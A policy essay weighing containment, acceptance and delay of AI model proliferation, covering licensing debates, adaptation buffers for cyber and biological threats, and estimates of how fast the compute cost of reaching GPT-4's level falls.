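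The charge of regulatory capture has some basis. Howard observed that many contributors to the paper by Anderljung and colleagues had links to OpenAI or Google, or to organisations funded by those companies' investors. The blog post *AI Licensing and the Thing About Moats* noted that Sam Altman had recommended licences to Congress some weeks after a leaked Google memo warned that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat" to keep competitors out. But commercial self-interest doesn't explain why MIRI wants a treaty that would stop OpenAI and Google from training their next models. Opponents of restrictions have interests too. The head of public policy at Stability AI, a company that publishes open models, warned in IEEE Spectrum (2024) that people developing models in "dorm rooms and dining tables" could not comply with licensing rules, and Microsoft (2026) published a letter calling for a strong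 American open-weight ecosystem. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow.

Kapoor and Narayanan also object on principle. They believe that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they count the prediction of an AI catastrophe among these. They also expect the restrictions to grow. A government that licensed models might go on to control open weights, published research and even the movement of researchers, and might claim the same powers over the next technology with dangerous uses. They ask supporters to say where the restrictions would stop.

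Their favourite precedent is encryption, software that scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. The US government restricted its export because criminals could use it, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. This is a good warning against panic, but encryption mainly protects people, so it is weak evidence about a technology that might help attackers more. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention dynamite, which led to terrorism and then to more FBI surveillance, as a case where society accepted greater government powers.

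### What acceptance would regulate instead

Kapoor and Narayanan admitted in 2023 that open AI "requires guardrails", and promised to suggest some later. They give their fullest proposal in a 2025 essay, where they argue that governments should put the main defences against misuse at the point where an attack has to succeed, because a model often lacks the information to distinguish harmful uses from legitimate ones. For example, a request for a persuasive email may look the same whether the email is meant to advertise a product or steal a password. Spam filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the fraudulent email whether a person or a machine wrote it. For biological weapons, the equivalent is to screen orders for synthetic DNA and control access to dangerous materials.

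Howard similarly wants to regulate the use of AI instead of its development. He supports the EU AI Act's approach of putting stricter duties on high-risk applications, such as those in medicine, and holding the people responsible for a harm liable for it. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would require safety checks beforehand. If people could make a pathogen with a benchtop DNA printer, he would secure all such printers. He admits this would be a big job, but a smaller one than restricting all the world's computers.

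Kapoor and Narayanan are more doubtful about lists of high-risk applications. An insurer might use AI to refuse a claim or merely to read a scanned form, and it makes little sense to apply the same rules to both uses just because they are in the same industry.

Their general strategy is resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong, without having to predict what. They want more research on risks, more technical expertise in government, transparency from developers, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who adopt AI. They think these measures are worth taking however AI develops. They also recommend promoting competition through open models, but acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They therefore want governments to do it cautiously and be ready to change course.

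Some people in this camp want less regulation than that. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that for now the greater risk with open models is losing innovation and liberty to government restrictions. But people can oppose containment without opposing AI regulation in general. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that Kapoor and Narayanan's argument doesn't apply to laws against the present harms of AI, such as deepfakes.

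The biggest practical weakness of resilience is that it requires a lot from governments. Licensing involves one agency and a few companies, while resilience involves hospitals, schools, power companies, laboratories and many agencies, most of which have other priorities and little money. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their 2026 essay that the US government is not known for being good at this, and call its record so far "underwhelming". They reply that it should get better at ordinary policymaking. That is reasonable advice, but it leaves their plan dependent on competence that governments don't yet have, which is close to their own objection that containment depends on powers governments don't yet have.

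### Can a licence fail and still stifle competition?

Mowshowitz, who fears that AI could kill everyone, thought Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 essay came close to contradicting itself. In *AI #16* he observed that people who call licensing unenforceable also tend to say it would stifle competition, and argued that a rule can hardly do so if it doesn't stop people from building models. He allowed that both claims could be true if licensing harmed other developers without stopping enough of them.

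That exception applies to much of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. A California start-up with an office, investors and lawyers will obey a licensing law or close, but a foreign government's laboratory or a criminal gang will ignore it. The law would then remove honest competitors and leave the people it was supposed to stop, roughly as Howard predicted a few weeks later.

In June 2026, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, the US Commerce Department cut off access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over concerns about hacking. They stayed offline worldwide for 18 days. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM 5.2, whose weights anyone could download. R Street, a think tank that opposes such restrictions, puts GLM 5.2's performance within one percentage point of leading American models, though it doesn't name the measure. Even if the gap was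 larger, the order stopped Anthropic's customers from using its models without affecting access to Zhipu's model.

Still, Mowshowitz's reply shows that the two harms limit each other. If people can easily get unlicensed models as good as the licensed ones, the licensed companies can't control speech or prices for long, unless the law also punishes people for using the alternatives. If those companies keep the lasting monopoly that Howard fears, the licence must be keeping powerful models away from most people, which is what its supporters wanted. Kapoor and Narayanan can consistently say that a licence would concentrate power for a few years and then stop working, but not that it would also give a few companies permanent control over models that too many people can build for anyone to police.

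### Slowing what cannot be stopped

Government efforts to slow the spread of these models could be worthwhile even if the models will spread eventually. Drug companies fight hard for patents even though patents expire. Someone who wants to allow the spread immediately has to show that the benefit of a few years' delay would be smaller than the harm done by securing it.

In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan cited a delay of "at most" a few years to show how little licensing could achieve, and hardly discussed what anyone might do with the time. In a more careful 2026 essay, they write that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare if governments do it well, and that restricting access to advanced systems "might be helpful in the short run". They consider export controls on chips a modest measure, though a poor way to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. They think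 such measures can gain only a few months, and they want governments to focus mostly on resilience.

They oppose relying on restrictions as the main defence. A stolen copy of the weights or a much cheaper training method could suddenly defeat the restrictions, leaving a society that had relied on them badly prepared. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) similarly warns that efforts to keep advanced models away from bad actors may divert money and political attention from improving cyber defences.

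Limits on AI might lead governments to neglect resilience, but there is little evidence for this. Kapoor and Narayanan mostly blame the neglect of resilience on veto points and slow procedures that have accumulated in Washington over decades, and these would exist without any limits on AI. Governments can also pursue both. Hendrycks and colleagues want to restrict dangerous models and use the time to protect infrastructure, while *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes combining open models with safeguards and investment in public readiness.

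### Models too dangerous to spread

If falling costs make the spread of GPT-4-level models inevitable, the same should be true of a model that could help a novice start a pandemic. That model would be just as dangerous even if nobody could prevent its spread. So even if supporters of acceptance are right that GPT-4 was harmless enough, they have to explain what they would do about the more dangerous model.

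Kapoor and Narayanan answer that the dangerous step usually happens outside the model. Someone who has instructions for a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, all of which society can make harder to get. In computer security, tools that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free for years, and defenders have used them to fix their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes like this were painful. When internet attacks were new, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and a similar change today would put many schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

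Howard argues that if everyone has access to powerful AI, far more people will use it for defence than for attack, because most people are not criminals. This is plausible for software, where one person can find a flaw and everyone can install the repair. It is much less reassuring for pandemics, because a single attacker might start one and millions of well-meaning people with the same model might not be able to stop it in time.

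Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and supports open models, would judge each danger separately. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (2026), he recalls that people also predicted serious harm from open versions of GPT-2 and GPT-4, and that those fears passed. He takes the hacking abilities of Mythos more seriously, and concedes that publishing a model's weights might be "morally grey" above some level of hacking ability. He opposes a general ban, but calls it a "total blessing" that open models reach a given ability 6 to 18 months after closed ones.

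Lambert also argues that anyone who downloaded a model like Mythos would still need expensive hardware to use it. By his rough estimate, running one would take about 100 H100 chips and cost $10,000 a day. That would exclude most teenagers, but not governments or rich criminal groups. Kapoor and Narayanan's own reasoning about hardware and algorithms also suggests that the price will fall.

The widest disagreement is about AI that escapes human control. Mowshowitz rightly complained that the 2023 licensing essay did not address the arguments about extinction. Kapoor and Narayanan address them in the 2025 essay, where they accept that if AI became a superintelligence, non-proliferation would be an appealing and "possibly even a necessary" policy. But they consider a catastrophe from loss of control speculative, meaning that the true risk might turn out to be zero. They expect people to keep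 control of important decisions and to give AI more responsibility only after it has proved reliable.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects this. The group expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and to become so capable that arguments about what it can't do are irrelevant. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many limits on AI's power lie outside the software, in the institutions that decide whether to use it, so a system couldn't remove them by improving its own design. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be "wrong wholesale".

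The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* rejects their view of AI but suggests that their policy conclusions may be correct because AI is abnormal, which would make it especially dangerous to slow down defenders while adversaries keep advancing.

The promise to change course if necessary is the least satisfying part of the answer for people who fear losing control of AI. A government could start restricting new models after a warning, but it could not recall the ones that people had already downloaded. It would also need ways to track chips and detect large training runs. These take time to set up, and a government that had followed Kapoor and Narayanan's advice against non-proliferation might not start building them until it already needed them.

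## The case for delay as a goal in itself

People who defend delay for its own sake expect a dangerous ability to spread eventually, as Kapoor and Narayanan do, and agree with Hendrycks and colleagues that its spread could kill a great many people. They want governments to delay the spread for as long as they reasonably can and use the time to build defences.

The clearest statement of this view is Toner's 2025 essay. She accepts that AI may soon help people attack power grids or make new bioweapons, and that society can't yet reliably stop such attacks. She objects only to the conclusion that governments must prevent the spread of such models indefinitely, because any given level of capability will keep getting cheaper to reproduce. To show where a permanent ban would lead, she imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear bomb keeps shrinking. Eventually the traces in ordinary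 soil are enough, and inspectors have to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land.

Toner complains that many supporters of open models end the argument there, although the danger remains even if a ban can't remove it. She proposes treating the gap between frontier models and generally available ones as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people can prepare for what they know attackers will soon be able to do. For cyberattacks, she suggests warning the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into widely used defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For pandemics, she lists screening of DNA orders, broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. She isn't an expert in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI)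 similarly calls the gap "preparation time" for cyber defenders.

### Two ways to lengthen the buffer

In Toner's essay, the buffer starts when people can clearly forecast a capability and ends when the capability is widely available. Clear forecasts that come earlier or wide availability that comes later would therefore lengthen the buffer.

Better forecasting makes the buffer start earlier. Toner's example is the uplift trial, in which a developer measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task such as making a bioweapon. OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun and that work on defences should begin too.

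Companies already tend to keep their best models private, and comparable open models follow months or years later. Targeted obstacles to release lengthen this lag. Toner thinks the lag is valuable and would support limited efforts to preserve it.

Sources differ on when the buffer begins. The summary of *Helen Toner*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, dates it from the first demonstration of the capability. Under that definition, better forecasting can't lengthen the buffer, and defenders who wait for a demonstration lose months they could have used to prepare. Forecasting is also less restrictive than delay, since it doesn't keep anybody from using a model. Its main risk is that defenders prepare for a capability that arrives late or never.

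Toner acknowledges that her strategy might fail. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, she is pessimistic about humanity's chances. Somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release. Infrastructure operators might also find their systems too hard to overhaul in time.

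She doesn't offer the strategy as an answer to loss of control. People have long experience of adapting to technologies that give criminals more powerful tools, but they have never lived with machines more capable than themselves. She is more open to policies aimed at the frontier as a response to that danger. Export controls can't stop someone from setting up eight chips in a basement, but they can reduce the number of organisations able to build the enormous clusters that leading models require.

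### When a capability arrives, and for whom

Sastry, Heim and colleagues reached a similar idea a year earlier by thinking about hardware, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They suggest that controls on compute may determine when a capability becomes available, to whom and for what purpose, but not whether it becomes available. Society would then have to use the delay to prepare. They present this as a research question, asking how far it is correct.

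To protect privacy and the wider economy, Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer hardware and regulate only the specialised AI chips used in data centres, which they estimate made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022. As algorithms and hardware improve, people will be able to do more with the exempt chips, including some dangerous things. The owners of large regulated clusters should still have better models, which Sastry and colleagues want them to use to develop defences first. A government could, for example, subsidise computing time for cybersecurity work. Toner thinks stronger models can defend against weaker ones to some extent, but not well enough to rely on that alone.

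Sastry and colleagues also describe a much more forceful tool, a compute reserve. One or more governments would buy most or all of the newest AI chips at market prices, then resell or lease them at a pace they chose. They might review the evidence every six months. If AI seemed to be moving too fast for society to adapt, they could fill only half of each order and tell companies and governments what to improve before the next review.

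The reserve would tie the length of a delay to progress on defences, which most proposals fail to do. It would also cost a great deal up front, raise the price of computing and give whoever ran it extraordinary power. Sastry and colleagues leave open whether anyone should have that power. The reserve would mostly slow frontier development, so it could postpone new dangers but would do much less about an old capability that people could already reproduce on exempt chips.

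### Defending a power grid

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the vague advice to "use the time to prepare" more concrete by dividing the path from a model to a disaster into five steps. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions on models act on the first two steps. Adaptation takes those as given and acts on the other three, much as a country can build sea walls as well as cut carbon emissions.

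One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure such as a power grid. State-level attackers have already cut off electricity in Ukrainian cities without help from AI. The fear is that a future model could give similar skills to small groups, which may worry less about retaliation than governments do. Society can respond in three ways:

- *Avoidance* makes the attempt harder or more costly. Governments can agree to track and prosecute attackers across borders, and get better at detecting intruders in infrastructure networks.
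- *Defence* makes an attempt less likely to succeed. Operators can use AI to find and repair flaws in their software, and warn each other about attacks.
- *Remedy* limits the damage from a successful attack. Hospitals can install backup power, engineers can practise restarting the grid, and compensation schemes can spread the cost.

Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and don't claim they are the best ones. Some look more dependable than others. A threat of prosecution will do little to deter people who don't fear retaliation. A hospital's backup generator works regardless of which model the attackers used, and it also helps after a storm, so it is worth having even if the AI forecast was wrong.

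The same three headings apply to other threats, but someone still has to do the work under each. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which society identifies a risk, assesses possible responses, carries out the best ones and measures whether they work. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers became widely understood, which is discouraging if the buffer lasts only months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested".

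Bernardi and colleagues recommend that developers release their most advanced systems in stages to give society more time. They still consider restrictions on models crucial, and worry that readers will take their paper as a reason to neglect those restrictions.

### When a delay is worth its cost

A delay is worthwhile if the harm it avoids is greater than the benefits people give up plus the cost of enforcement. How much harm it avoids depends largely on whether defenders finish their work before the capability spreads.

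Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, support giving cyber defenders early access to powerful models, but they acknowledge the drawbacks. Useful and even lifesaving innovations reach the public later, outsiders can't easily check a developer's claims about a model they aren't allowed to use, and some organisations get the technology while others don't. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) makes a similar point about countries, where defenders may lose access because of the price or another state's export decision while their adversaries still have it. A delay that protects everybody else could leave those defenders worse off.

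Delay also has no value if nobody uses the extra time. Ee and Kraprayoon compare an unused buffer to China's "zero Covid" policy, which largely kept the virus out for about two years. But China's vaccines were less potent than the Western mRNA ones, and many vulnerable elderly people had not taken them, so a wave of deaths followed when the policy ended. To avoid a similar outcome in cybersecurity, Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which defenders need help first, turn AI models into tools that a hospital or water utility can use, and deliver those tools to the defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) warns that market incentives alone won't ensure that even leading organisations adopt such tools in time. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, the models of 2026 sped up the discovery of software flaws but not their repair.

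An invented example shows how much depends on the type of defence. Suppose a defence takes 12 months to build, starting on the first day of the buffer. Attackers strike once, as soon as the capability is generally available, and would do $1.2 billion of damage without the defence. Each extra month of delay costs $30 million in lost benefits and enforcement.

An all-or-nothing defence gives no protection until it is complete. Screening DNA orders comes close to this, because a buyer turned away by one supplier can go to another that doesn't screen. A gradual defence protects more people as it grows. Seat belts and airbags, which *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* uses as examples, worked this way because they protected people in the cars that had them. Each month of work on a gradual defence might, for example, prevent a twelfth of the damage.

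| Length of buffer | Damage with an all-or-nothing defence | Damage with a gradual defence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $1.2 billion | $800 million |
| 10 months | $1.2 billion | $200 million |
| 14 months | None | None |

Extending the buffer from 4 months to 10 costs $180 million. This prevents $600 million of damage with the gradual defence, but none with the all-or-nothing defence, which is still two months from completion. Extending the buffer from 10 months to 14 costs another $120 million and prevents $1.2 billion of damage with the all-or-nothing defence, but only $200 million with the gradual one. The last two months prevent no further damage, because both defences are complete after 12.

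Nobody knows exactly how long the buffer or the work will last, so an extension that looks useless on the planned schedule might still be worthwhile if it makes finishing in time more likely. Six more months, at a cost of $180 million, would be justified if they raised the chance of completing the all-or-nothing defence in time by more than 15 percentage points.

The results also depend heavily on the assumption of a single, immediate attack. If attackers instead do $100 million of damage every month until the defence is complete, the all-or-nothing defence gives the same results as the gradual one did: $800 million of damage after a 4-month buffer, $200 million after 10 months and none after 14. An unfinished defence is therefore the biggest problem when one early attack could do most of the damage, as a pandemic might.

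The example also shows why forecasting is useful. If evaluators foresee the capability four months earlier, and defenders start work then, the buffer grows from 10 months to 14 without anyone having to wait longer for the model.

Finally, the answer depends on how much damage is at stake. If it were $100 million instead of $1.2 billion, extending the delay from 4 months to 10 would save only $50 million even with a gradual defence, and would still cost $180 million. This makes the argument hard to apply to GPT-4-level models. In 2023 even supporters of containment mostly didn't think such a model could cause a catastrophe, so it was unclear which defence a delay was supposed to leave time for. Toner's argument works best for a specific dangerous ability, and it applies to a GPT-4-level model only if the model has one.

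### Objections from both sides

Supporters of acceptance can object that delay is still a form of containment. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan list three features of an extraordinary government intervention: it acts on predicted harm, it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal policymaking process. A compulsory six-month wait before releasing a model would have the first two features, and an emergency order imposing the wait would have all three. Defenders also rarely finish all their work, so an official who wants to extend the wait will almost always have a reason.

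A delay that governments renew indefinitely is containment. Supporters can avoid this only if they are willing to end the delay, either on a fixed date or when another month would do more harm than good. Toner's version mostly avoids the problem because it relies on companies continuing to keep their best models private for a while, which needs no surveillance. But that also makes it fragile, because the delay ends as soon as one capable developer publishes its best model.

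Toner thinks the two positions are often closer than they sound. When she presses people who call for non-proliferation, many want only modest things, such as postponing open releases by a year or two, or giving defenders access before attackers. Many also worry about AI takeover at least as much as misuse, and she suspects they talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable. She sees Hendrycks and colleagues as an exception because she reads them as wanting to prevent access indefinitely. But they too want to use the time to build defences, so her disagreement with them may be smaller than she thinks.

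Supporters of containment can argue that delay concedes too much. The LessWrong discussion *Falling AI costs and the proliferation of offensive* includes an argument that the United States and China are likely to cooperate on a lasting non-proliferation regime. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together against the spread of nuclear and biological weapons, despite being further apart ideologically and economically than the United States and China are now. If such an agreement is possible, a government that plans only for delay is giving up too early.

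The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks. As Sastry and colleagues point out, knowing how to design a bomb is often not enough to make one, whereas somebody who downloads a model's weights avoids the expense of training it. Two superpowers could limit who trains new models, but to keep those models from spreading, their agreement would also have to prevent every leak and deliberate release.

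A more serious worry is that some defences may never be good enough. *Beyond the Binary* replies that preparing for the remaining risks is "not a concession to failure" and should reinforce efforts to govern AI, not replace them. That is a good answer if preparation works, but if a capability gives attackers a lasting advantage, delay only postpones the harm. Several years without an attack would still be valuable, but the case for trying to contain that capability becomes much stronger. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the balance between offensive and defensive uses of AI as uncertain, so neither side of this debate can assume that the balance supports its case.

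### Four questions of fact

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much freedom people should give up to reduce a small risk of catastrophe. The rest is about four questions that evidence can help answer.

1. How fast does the cost of reaching a fixed capability fall? Containment needs it to fall slowly enough that governments can keep track of everyone able to train such a model. Acceptance assumes that they soon can't. Delay needs only enough time to build a defence.
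2. How soon could anyone download a GPT-4-level model, and who published it? A long gap with few publishers would favour containment, and a short one with publishers in many countries would favour acceptance.
3. How much harm did these models make possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools? If the answer is very little, neither containing nor delaying them was worth much, however long the gap lasted.
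4. What do defenders do with a delay, and do they finish in time? Supporters of delay need them to complete useful work before the capability spreads, or at least to be safer with every month that passes.

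## How fast the cost of reaching GPT-4's level falls

Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year because chipmakers sell more computation per dollar and developers learn to reach the same ability with less computation (algorithmic efficiency). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run improvement in hardware at about 1.5x a year. If the computation a model needs also falls to a third each year, the two gains multiply, and its training cost falls by a factor of 4.5 (1.5 × 3) a year. A $10 million training run would then cost about $2.2 million a year later and just under $500,000 the year after that.

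Costs have fallen this fast before. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to label the photographs in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

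### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe training as two conversions. Hardware turns an investment of *i* dollars into a compute budget, and algorithms turn that budget into performance *p*:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Over time, reaching a given level of performance takes less and less investment, so more people can afford it (the access effect). A given investment also yields better and better performance (the performance effect).

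Suppose a leading AI company, a mid-sized firm and a hobbyist each have a constant budget, and none of them can yet train a model with some ability X. The leading company can after one round of improvements, the mid-sized firm after a second, and the hobbyist after a third, but by then the leading company's models can do far more than X. In practice its lead is usually even bigger, because leading companies also raise their spending and keep their best methods secret.

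The performance effect helps a government that targets frontier models, because dangerous abilities will probably appear first in models from the few companies that spend the most. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to make those companies test for such abilities and share what they find. The companies' lead may help defenders find software flaws before attackers do, but in biology even an excellent model might fail to find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped design.

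The access effect works against a government that tries to restrict a fixed level of capability, because more organisations can afford to train a GPT-4-level model every year. Pilz and colleagues, like Toner, would mostly use the time before an ability spreads to build defences. They would also prepare restrictions for abilities that heavily favour attackers and for models that nobody can control. However, they doubt that even strict oversight of compute could fully stop the spread.

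### A forecast from March 2024

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) turned these trends into dollar figures. He assumed that the computation available per dollar doubles every 2.1 years and that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months. Together these cut the cost of a given ability by a factor of about 3.7 a year, or roughly 740 over five years, which he rounds to 1,000. At his rounded rate, the $100 million that people usually quote for GPT-4 would fall to about $100,000 in five years.

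His own starting figure was lower because he counted only the final training run, which he estimated cost $50 million in 2022. He projected that training an equivalent model would cost $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026.

Scharre also considered developers who couldn't buy new chips, as the United States intended for China. If the controls worked perfectly, by 2027 such a developer would pay about ten times as much as its rivals for the same computation, making it too expensive for it to train frontier models. But at the rate of algorithmic progress he used, better methods would offset that tenfold cost difference in 2.3 years, and those methods are free to anyone who can read about them. He therefore expected developers without new chips to reach any given ability only two to three years after the leaders.

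A low training cost also makes it more likely that someone who trains such a model will publish it. Scharre gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator whose first version cost $600,000 to train.

His forecast assumes that developers keep sharing their methods. Leading companies had already begun to withhold them, and he acknowledged that this could slow the fall in cost.

### Why the estimates run from 3x to 60x

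Scharre took his rate of algorithmic progress from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their 95% confidence interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7x a year, which people usually round to 3x, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x.

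Anson Ho, the study's lead author, has since become less sure of its estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he gives an interval of 1.5x to 64x, calculated with newer data. He also describes a criticism by Parker Whitfill as potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". The criticism is that the study assumed every developer had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. The true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower.

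Newer estimates are mostly higher. In a 2025 study, Ho and other researchers estimated progress at about 6x a year, with intervals from 2x to 50x depending on which family of models they used for calibration. Aaron Scher, who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, estimated 16x to 60x a year in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

Scher took an index that averages ten benchmarks and divided it into levels five points apart. For each level, he listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then drew a line through them to see how fast the compute requirement fell. The median rate of decline was 16x a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was 57x.

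Part of the gap comes from what each study counts. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2023, developers have gained a lot from later stages, especially reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on some benchmarks as much as they would have with ten times the compute. These models also cost more to use because they write much more text for each answer, which offsets some of the saving from cheaper training.

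Scher also measured how fast the compute needed for an ability falls after somebody first reaches it, a slightly different rate that he calls catch-up. This is the right measure for the spread of GPT-4-level models. Progress at the frontier, meaning how much further a leading company could get with the same compute, may be slower. Developers who are catching up know that the goal is possible, often know roughly how the leader reached it, and can train on the outputs of the leader's model (distillation). DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with about 3% of BERT's training compute.

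But the data are limited. Scher's estimates range from 2x to 30,000x a year depending on the capability level, and some of the extreme values don't reflect breakthroughs in method. For example, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach one level, using an enormous amount of compute, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less. Newer models may also do better on benchmarks because their developers trained them for those tests or because the questions had leaked into the training data.

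GPT-4 scored 21.5 on Scher's index, and he found that the compute needed to score 20 or more fell by 8.6x a year between March 2023 and July 2025. He had eight models for this trend line, more than for any other, and the rate never fell below 7.8x when he left out each model in turn. This rate is still probably too high, because the index includes tasks that developers weren't yet training for in early 2023. A newer model can therefore match GPT-4's score without matching everything GPT-4 could do.

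One commenter called the method unreliable and objected mainly to Scher's precision, but agreed that 3x was too low for catch-up. The commenter predicted that the compute needed to match a strong recent DeepSeek model would fall about thirteenfold within a year.

The price of using models gives a partial cross-check. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance fell by between 9x and 900x a year. Much of this fall came from cheaper hardware, changes in pricing and smaller models that cost more to train but less to run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a study that tried to remove the effects of competition and hardware and found a fall of about 3x a year. It also quotes Dario Amodei's guess of about 4x.

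The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2x to 6x a year. Ho's best guess, which includes the later stages of training, is 10x, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. For GPT-4's level in particular, 3x to 9x a year fits the evidence best.

### Do smaller developers get the same gains?

All these figures describe the cheapest known way to reach a given level of capability, and not everyone can use it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested where the gains come from by training very small models. They changed one ingredient at a time, such as the optimiser or how the model represents word order, and measured how much compute each change saved. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Combining the changes, including the switch to the design that modern language models use, reduced compute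 by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate savings would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

They then compared that design, the transformer, with the older LSTM at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. According to Epoch AI, it needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending this trend to 2023 training budgets suggests a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. At very small scales, methods may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than hardware did.

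*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias towards large training runs as conclusively shown. Ho finds it plausible but points out that the experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of the scale to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate the results.

If they are right, people with little computing power have gained much less than the headline rates suggest. This only modestly supports the case for containment, because training a GPT-4-level model still takes a large run, and the better methods work well at that scale.

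GPT-4 was already a transformer, and researchers had published the better balance between model size and text in 2022, so neither change can have made GPT-4's level much cheaper to reach since. The steep trend up to 2023 therefore did not guarantee that the cost would keep falling, and the fall that Scher measured must have other causes.

Ho thinks the biggest source of savings is better data. Developers now filter their text carefully, pay specialists for examples and have existing models write training material. If much of the saving comes from learning from stronger models, a government that restricted access to those models could make weaker ones more expensive to copy, at least for developers who couldn't collect enough outputs through a paid service.

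Know-how also spreads unevenly. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to 61x in the compute they need to reach the same level. At 6x a year, a 61x gap equals about 2.3 years of progress, so a newcomer could pay far more than the most efficient developer. Over the period the paper covers, advances shared by all developers improved efficiency by only 7.5x, but the compute needed for modest levels of ability fell by up to 8,000x when the best techniques of particular companies and models are included.

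### How long a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would last

GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 20 times the limit of 10²⁴ that several supporters of containment proposed. If the compute needed to reach the same ability falls by a factor *r* each year, a GPT-4-level run drops below the limit after log 20 / log *r* years. The table counts from March 2023 and also shows the time until such a run drops below 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring would start under MIRI's draft treaty. The last column is based on MIRI's estimate that 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars.

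| Yearly fall in compute | Below 10²⁴ FLOP | Below 10²² FLOP | Cost of the training run in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.7 years (late 2025) | 6.9 years (2030) | $740,000 |
| 6x | 1.7 years (late 2024) | 4.2 years (2027) | $93,000 |
| 8.6x | 1.4 years (mid-2024) | 3.5 years (late 2026) | $31,000 |
| 16x | 1.1 years (spring 2024) | 2.7 years (late 2025) | $5,000 |

The lowest prices are hard to believe and are a reason to doubt that the fastest rates apply to GPT-4's level for long.

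Actual models are firmer evidence. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴, are both stronger than GPT-4 and took a fifth and a quarter of its compute, respectively. At MIRI's price for compute, they would cost roughly $4 million and $5 million to train. But both used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so they only set an upper bound on the compute needed to reach GPT-4's level and don't show that anyone has reached it with less than 10²⁴.

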